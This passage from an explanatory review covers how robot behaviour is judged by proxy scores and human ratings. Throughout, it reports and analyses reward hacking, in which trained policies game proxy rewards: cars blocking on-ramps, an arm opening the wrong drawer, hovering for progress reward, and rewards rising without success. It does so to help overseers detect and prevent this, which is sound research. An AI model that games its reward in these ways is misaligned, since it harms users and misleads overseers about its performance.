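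In peg insertion, the attempts that people rated highest tended not to be the shortest or smoothest. Genua and colleagues say that the raters preferred attempts in which the robot aligned the peg precisely with the hole. In one successful attempt that SPECTRA marked down, the peg missed the hole and pushed against the box before going in. Their explanation fits the results, but nine attempts is a very small sample. With nine pairs, a rank correlation has to be about 0.7 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the five correlations is. The progress-based score's correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.74 on all fifteen peg attempts to 0.13 on the successes. This drop is more informative, since it suggests that the score mostly separated successes from failures.

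Raters did not always care most about position. Among successful attempts at closing a drawer, SPECTRA's correlation with human ratings was only 0.22, while low jerk's was 0.54. There is little to misplace when closing a drawer, so the raters seem to have judged how smoothly the robot moved. For stacking cubes, shorter paths correlated best with the ratings. A developer who used SPECTRA for every task would therefore miss some of what people noticed.

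Genua and colleagues acknowledge that SPECTRA measures how closely an attempt follows the demonstrations, so it would give a low score to a good method that doesn't appear in them. It depends on correctly dividing the task into steps and, on physical robots, on accurate estimates of where the objects are. It handles only rigid objects and tasks simple enough to script. It tracks only the gripper, the task's own objects and the surface that supports them, so it would probably not account for a laptop under a cup.

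The demonstrations can also encode a preference. If the can's label faces the user in every demonstration, SPECTRA will treat that direction as a constraint. An overseer who can produce or choose the demonstrations can therefore set the standard without writing a rubric.

The researchers scored 360 attempts in which a person controlled a physical robot arm. All of them had passed visual inspection, but SPECTRA gave 13 a score of zero because a cube or can was slightly out of place. Genua and colleagues present this as imprecision that people overlook. But if an overseer sees where the can is and is satisfied, the score of zero may be wrong. The researchers didn't collect quality ratings for the physical attempts, so the correlations of 0.81 and 0.61 apply only to simulation.

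### What people make of a success rate

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how non-experts use success rates, which may be the only information a user has when deciding whether to let a robot handle dishes. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks.

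The participants considered 16 household tasks from published evaluations of physical robots, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. For each task, they received some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task it had done before. They said how comfortable and confident they felt, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random, with the probability of success set to the robot's actual success rate.

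Participants broadly used the success rates as an expert would. They were more comfortable having the robot do the task at home when the rate was higher, and the rate explained about 26% of the variation in comfort. At the end, most participants agreed that each kind of information was useful.

| Information | Agreed it was useful |
|---|---|
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Estimated success rate | 79% |
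| How the robot failed at a similar task | 71% |
| How the robot was likely to fail | 63% |

Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable, but that is not a reason to withhold them. Someone who learns that the robot may drop a vase has good reason to feel less comfortable and stand closer.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and even with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have done slightly better. However, the researchers inferred the predictions from whether people agreed that they were confident in the robot. They counted agreement as predicting success and any other answer, including no opinion, as predicting failure. This would make cautious people seem worse at predicting than they were.

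People may also place too much confidence in a high rate. When they reported the greatest confidence, the average estimated success rate was about 76%, or roughly one failure in four attempts. The rates themselves can be imprecise when they are based on few attempts. In one of the study's examples, a robot succeeded four times out of five, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

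The "estimates" in the study were measured success rates that the researchers presented as the robot's own predictions. A robot's actual estimates may be much less accurate, so the result shows how people use good estimates, but not whether robots can provide them. In written answers, 30 participants preferred estimates for the task at hand and 31 preferred real results from a similar task. Some said they would ignore the real results if the tasks weren't similar enough.

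Many participants asked for information that a success rate leaves out, including the robot's speed and strength, how it handles unexpected obstacles, how serious its failures are and whether it can recover from them. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report both the most common failures and the worst ones.

The researchers also questioned 14 people who watched a physical arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. The arm sometimes hovered over a can without grasping it and sometimes dropped one onto the table. Both count as failures in a success rate, and a rubric based on how far the can got might even score the drop higher. One participant worried about a can landing on their ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone".

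## What happens when robots are selected or trained on a proxy

A developer can use a proxy to pick the best rollouts from a large collection, or to train a policy that scores higher. Picking rollouts doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so a correlation between the proxy and human assessment measured on that behaviour helps predict how people would judge the selected rollouts. The correlation may change after training, because training changes the behaviour.

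### Choosing the top 1%

Suppose proxy scores and human ratings are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A rollout with a proxy score of $z$ then has an expected human rating of $rz$. The top 1% of proxy scores begin at 2.326 and average

$$\frac{\varphi(2.326)}{0.01} \approx 2.67$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. Choosing the top 1% therefore raises the expected human rating by $2.67r$ standard deviations.

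In the simulated comparison by Genua and colleagues, the progress-based score had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.50 over all attempts and 0.25 among successes. Under the normal model, the expected gain is roughly 1.33 standard deviations at 0.50 and 0.67 at 0.25. These estimates are approximate because the model is being applied to rank correlations and ratings on a five-point scale. Even at 0.25, the score would be worth using to sort thousands of recordings, although about a quarter of the selected rollouts would still be worse than average.

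Large, rare errors can remove this gain completely. A progress model might match human ratings perfectly, except that a reflection in the camera adds 10 standard deviations to the score in a random 1% of rollouts. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings would be 0.71 and its rank correlation 0.98, which most researchers would consider high. The normal formula predicts a gain of 1.89 from choosing the top 1%, but the actual gain would be zero because those are the rollouts with the reflection, and their quality is average.

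Choosing the top 10% would have gained 1.62, so being more selective made the result worse. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. With such errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge scoring error than from an exceptional rollout. A correlation over the whole collection hardly reveals the problem, but a developer who watched twenty of the top-scoring rollouts would probably spot it.

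A robot can also use a proxy to select actions while it works. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposes several short sequences of actions, predicts a video of what each would do, and picks the one with the highest estimated progress. Each extra candidate is another chance for the model to pick a sequence because of an error in the video or the estimate. The same estimates also train the policy. Training on a bad pick does more harm than carrying it out once, because it makes similar movements more likely from then on.

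### How training breaks a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls this problem *reward hacking* and defines it relative to a reference policy, which might be the robot's current behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

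One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The cup task can go wrong in the same way. In this invented example, the proxy is task progress plus a bonus for speed, and we treat each attempt as a single decision.

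| What the robot does | Share of attempts | Proxy reward | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the cup carefully | 50% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Fails to pick it up | 49% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Throws it onto the shelf | 1% | 1.5 | −1 |

The correlation between the last two columns, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is 0.89. A policy that maximises the proxy throws the cup every time, which raises the average proxy reward from 0.66 to 1.5 and lowers the average value to the overseer from 0.49 to −1. The original correlation was correct, but throws were too rare to affect it much.

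Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in average true reward and proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy, then

$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the reference policy's. Always throwing the cup makes a 1% event a hundred times as common. This gives a $\chi^2$ of 99, and the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 3.1 standard deviations. A policy that places the cup carefully in 80% of attempts and still throws it in 1% has moved much less. The formula guarantees it a gain of at least 0.36 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.58.

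The practical advice is to penalise a policy for moving too far from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this only in simulation, in five settings. In the traffic simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −2.28 (higher is better). A policy trained on average speed alone scored −57.38, and one trained with the best penalty of the kind their theorem suggests scored −1.15.

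The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalising changes in individual doses did not improve on the reference policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the patient's states and doses together improved on it. A robot arm could have the same problem if small changes to each movement leave the cup somewhere new.

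These results are slightly better than a developer could expect in practice, since the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that easily wouldn't need a proxy. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires $r$, so somebody still has to rate the reference policy's behaviour. A strong penalty also limits what the robot can learn, because it keeps the robot's policy close to the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never picks up the cup, a robot trained with a strong penalty can't learn to pick it up reliably.

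### Paying for progress

Progress is an attractive reward because a robot rewarded only for finishing may practise for a long time without receiving any reward. But rewarding current progress at every step can favour stalling over finishing. Suppose the arm is holding the cup just above the shelf, with progress at 0.9, and the attempt ends when it puts the cup down. Putting the cup down gives a reward of 1.0 once, while hovering gives 0.9 at every step.

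Rewarding only the change in progress removes this incentive, because the robot gets the last 0.1 for finishing and nothing for hovering. The developer also has to subtract reward when progress is lost, or the robot could collect reward by moving the cup back and forth. Even then, moving it back and forth can yield a tiny net reward, because learning algorithms usually multiply rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, gaining 0.1 now and losing it one step later leaves a net reward of 0.001.

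*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, removes that profit too. It adds a term to the task's own reward $r_t$:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Phi$ is progress, which the developer sets to zero once the attempt ends. Over a whole attempt, the discounted extra terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started, so they can't change which policy is best.

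The table compares the arm's two options from 0.9, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a task reward of 1 for finishing.

| Reward | Finish now | Hover for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress at every step | 1.0 | 90 |
| Change in progress | 0.1 | 0 |
| Task reward only | 1.0 | 0 |
| Task reward with shaping | 0.1 | −0.9 |

In both of the last two rows, finishing scores 1.0 more than hovering. Shaping gives the robot feedback along the way, but the task reward still sets the goal. This is guaranteed even if the progress model is wrong, although a bad model can slow learning. The progress model's errors do affect the goal if the model also decides when the task is finished, or if the reward is based only on changes in progress. In either case, the robot earns reward for an empty gripper if the model mistakes it for a placed cup.

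Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) also tested shaping in *SOLE-R1*, but found that a reward equal to current progress at every step was sufficient. This doesn't contradict the hovering argument, which assumes that finishing ends the rewards. If an attempt instead runs for a fixed time, a robot that has finished keeps getting the maximum reward, so it would get less by hovering at 0.9.

Progress rewards can work well on physical robots. Tan and colleagues combined shaping with their Robo-Dopamine progress model, which they adapted to each new task with a single demonstration. They report that a policy's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. Their experiments covered more than ten simulated tasks and eight physical ones.

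Tan and colleagues also offer an optional defence against falsely high progress estimates. The model estimates progress by comparison with the start and with the goal. The two estimates tend to be similar in familiar situations and to diverge in unfamiliar ones, so the system gives less weight to an update when they are far apart. An error that raises both estimates equally would not reduce that weight.

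A rise in success doesn't prove that the progress estimates were accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate estimator can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Rewards that rose without success

SOLE-R1 is a model that generates written reasoning and estimates of progress from video of a robot. Schroeder and colleagues tested it and several alternatives, each as the only source of reward, on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations. Using SOLE-R1, they reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 using GPT-5 and 5 using Gemini.

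The researchers then compared the highest progress each model estimated with the robot's actual success. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, so estimated progress was high while actual success was low. When SOLE-R1 failed, both were more often low, and its estimates were too flat or noisy to learn from. An overseer would much prefer this second kind of failure, because a low score reveals a problem and gives them a reason to investigate.

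The researchers reduced reward hacking partly by training the model on bad behaviour. They inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards. When they used only expert demonstrations with simple reversals, without the more realistic mistakes, reward hacking increased substantially. The physical experiments used only one training run per task, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

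In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to detect whether it had succeeded. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model had been signalling success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

Their remedy changes the wording of the instruction and leaves the model alone. They cut a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, with labels for whether the task was complete by then. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system keeps one if it improves

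$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

Because the weight is small, avoiding false successes matters far more than catching every real one. On a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% to 0% and true positives fell from 100% to 68.8%, which raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model answer "no" every time would score 1.000, so the researchers repeat the search from several starting points to avoid settling on such an instruction.

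Missing almost a third of the successes was acceptable. A physical robot arm learning to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts with the tuned instruction than with the original one. Its success rate was about as high as with a success test that the researchers had defined by hand.

The tuned instructions aren't always ones an overseer would write. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording may fit the demonstrations too closely. Another concern is that every clip comes from a successful demonstration, so many clips show unfinished work, but probably none show the wrong can being picked up.

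### Success and the wrong drawer

A proxy reward can also increase both a robot's success rate and how often it makes a particular mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. After five training runs, the success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points on average, and the rate at which the arm failed by opening the upper drawer had risen by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and these failures by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

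The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 attempts.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on actual completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have considered the second row a good result. Checking Robometer beforehand might not have helped either. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is barely better than guessing.

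Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because both scored well above the average attempt. A failure doesn't have to outscore successes for this to happen. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32 because most failures achieved very little. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. For example, if $1/\beta = 2$ and every attempt gets the average score for its type, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The real training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-drawer failures.

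By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this isn't reward hacking if the true reward counts only successes, since those increased. But if the overseer dislikes a wrong drawer about as much as they like the right one, the 10.9-point increase in wrong drawers slightly outweighs the 10.2-point increase in right ones, and the training has made the robot worse. In two other simulated runs that used a different training method, wrong drawers became the main outcome and successes fell, so those runs would count as reward hacking whether or not the true reward penalizes wrong drawers.

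Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that developers can run before training. Developers run the initial policy, label the attempts and compare the average score for each label. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The prediction was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A person could label that many by hand, but would first have to think of the wrong-object category.

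After each attempt, the repair uses the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, then renders the images again and gives those to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show it closed. In a block-stacking task, training on the ordinary Robometer reward had raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, and the repaired reward reduced it to zero. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

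The repaired reward needs a simulator during training and deals with only one kind of mistake. It would not discourage the arm from tilting the coffee cup, since the cup is the object the instruction names.

### What substitution requires

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Waiting to see whether patients survive can take years, so a trial may measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is justified. The surrogate $S$ has to be related to the true outcome $T$, and it has to capture the whole effect of the treatment $Z$:

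$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing their treatment should not improve our prediction of the outcome. A correlation between $S$ and $T$ doesn't ensure this. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial found that patients taking two of these drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

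For robots, $T$ can be the overseer's rating, $S$ the proxy score and $Z$ whether the rollout comes from before or after training. Suppose rollouts with a progress score of 1.0 were rated 4.5 on average before training and 3 afterwards, because the robot had started scraping the cup along the shelf. The same score now corresponds to a lower rating, so the proxy fails the criterion.

The drawer experiment suggests the same kind of failure, but with task success instead of a rating. Training on Robometer raised the average Robometer score by 0.137, while training on actual completion raised it by only 0.062. Yet training on Robometer raised success no more than training on completion did. The same rise in score seems to represent different amounts of success depending on how the robot was trained. These are averages, so a strict test would compare individual attempts with similar scores.

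Prentice's criterion is hard to prove because a small study can easily miss a real difference. It also applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another. Robot training adds another difficulty because the policy may adjust to the surrogate thousands of times. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model has to be more faithful the harder a policy optimises against it.

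Developers can still look for ways the criterion fails. The proxy should agree with the overseer on policies that weren't used to develop it, including bad ones. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models need data on bad behaviour, and compares such models with human rankings of real rollouts. In one of its examples, a robot appears to make progress moving an object but knocks over a bowl on the way. If nothing falls over in the test rollouts, developers can't tell from them whether a model would penalise that.

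A proxy should also agree with human assessment among successful rollouts, because one that only separates failures from successes becomes less useful as the policy improves and fails less often.

Agreement between the proxy and human ratings should also hold across different users. If faster handovers raise nine people's ratings by half a point each and lower a tenth person's by three points, the average still rises by 0.15 points. Training on that average will keep making the robot faster, even if the tenth person is frightened. Researchers therefore need to report agreement for each user or group as well as overall.

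Finally, people have to judge the robot again after training, without knowing which policy they are watching. They also need to see what the reward model may have missed. In the 2017 grasping case, that would have required more than the one camera view.

Ruling out rare problems takes a great many fresh checks. If an overseer watches 100 randomly chosen rollouts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad rollouts could plausibly be as high as 3%. For an arm that makes 2,880 attempts a day, that is about 86 bad attempts. Lowering that upper limit to one a day would take more than 8,000 checks with no bad rollouts. It may be better for the overseer to check a mixture of random rollouts, to estimate how common problems are, and the highest-scoring ones, because training will produce more of whatever they contain.
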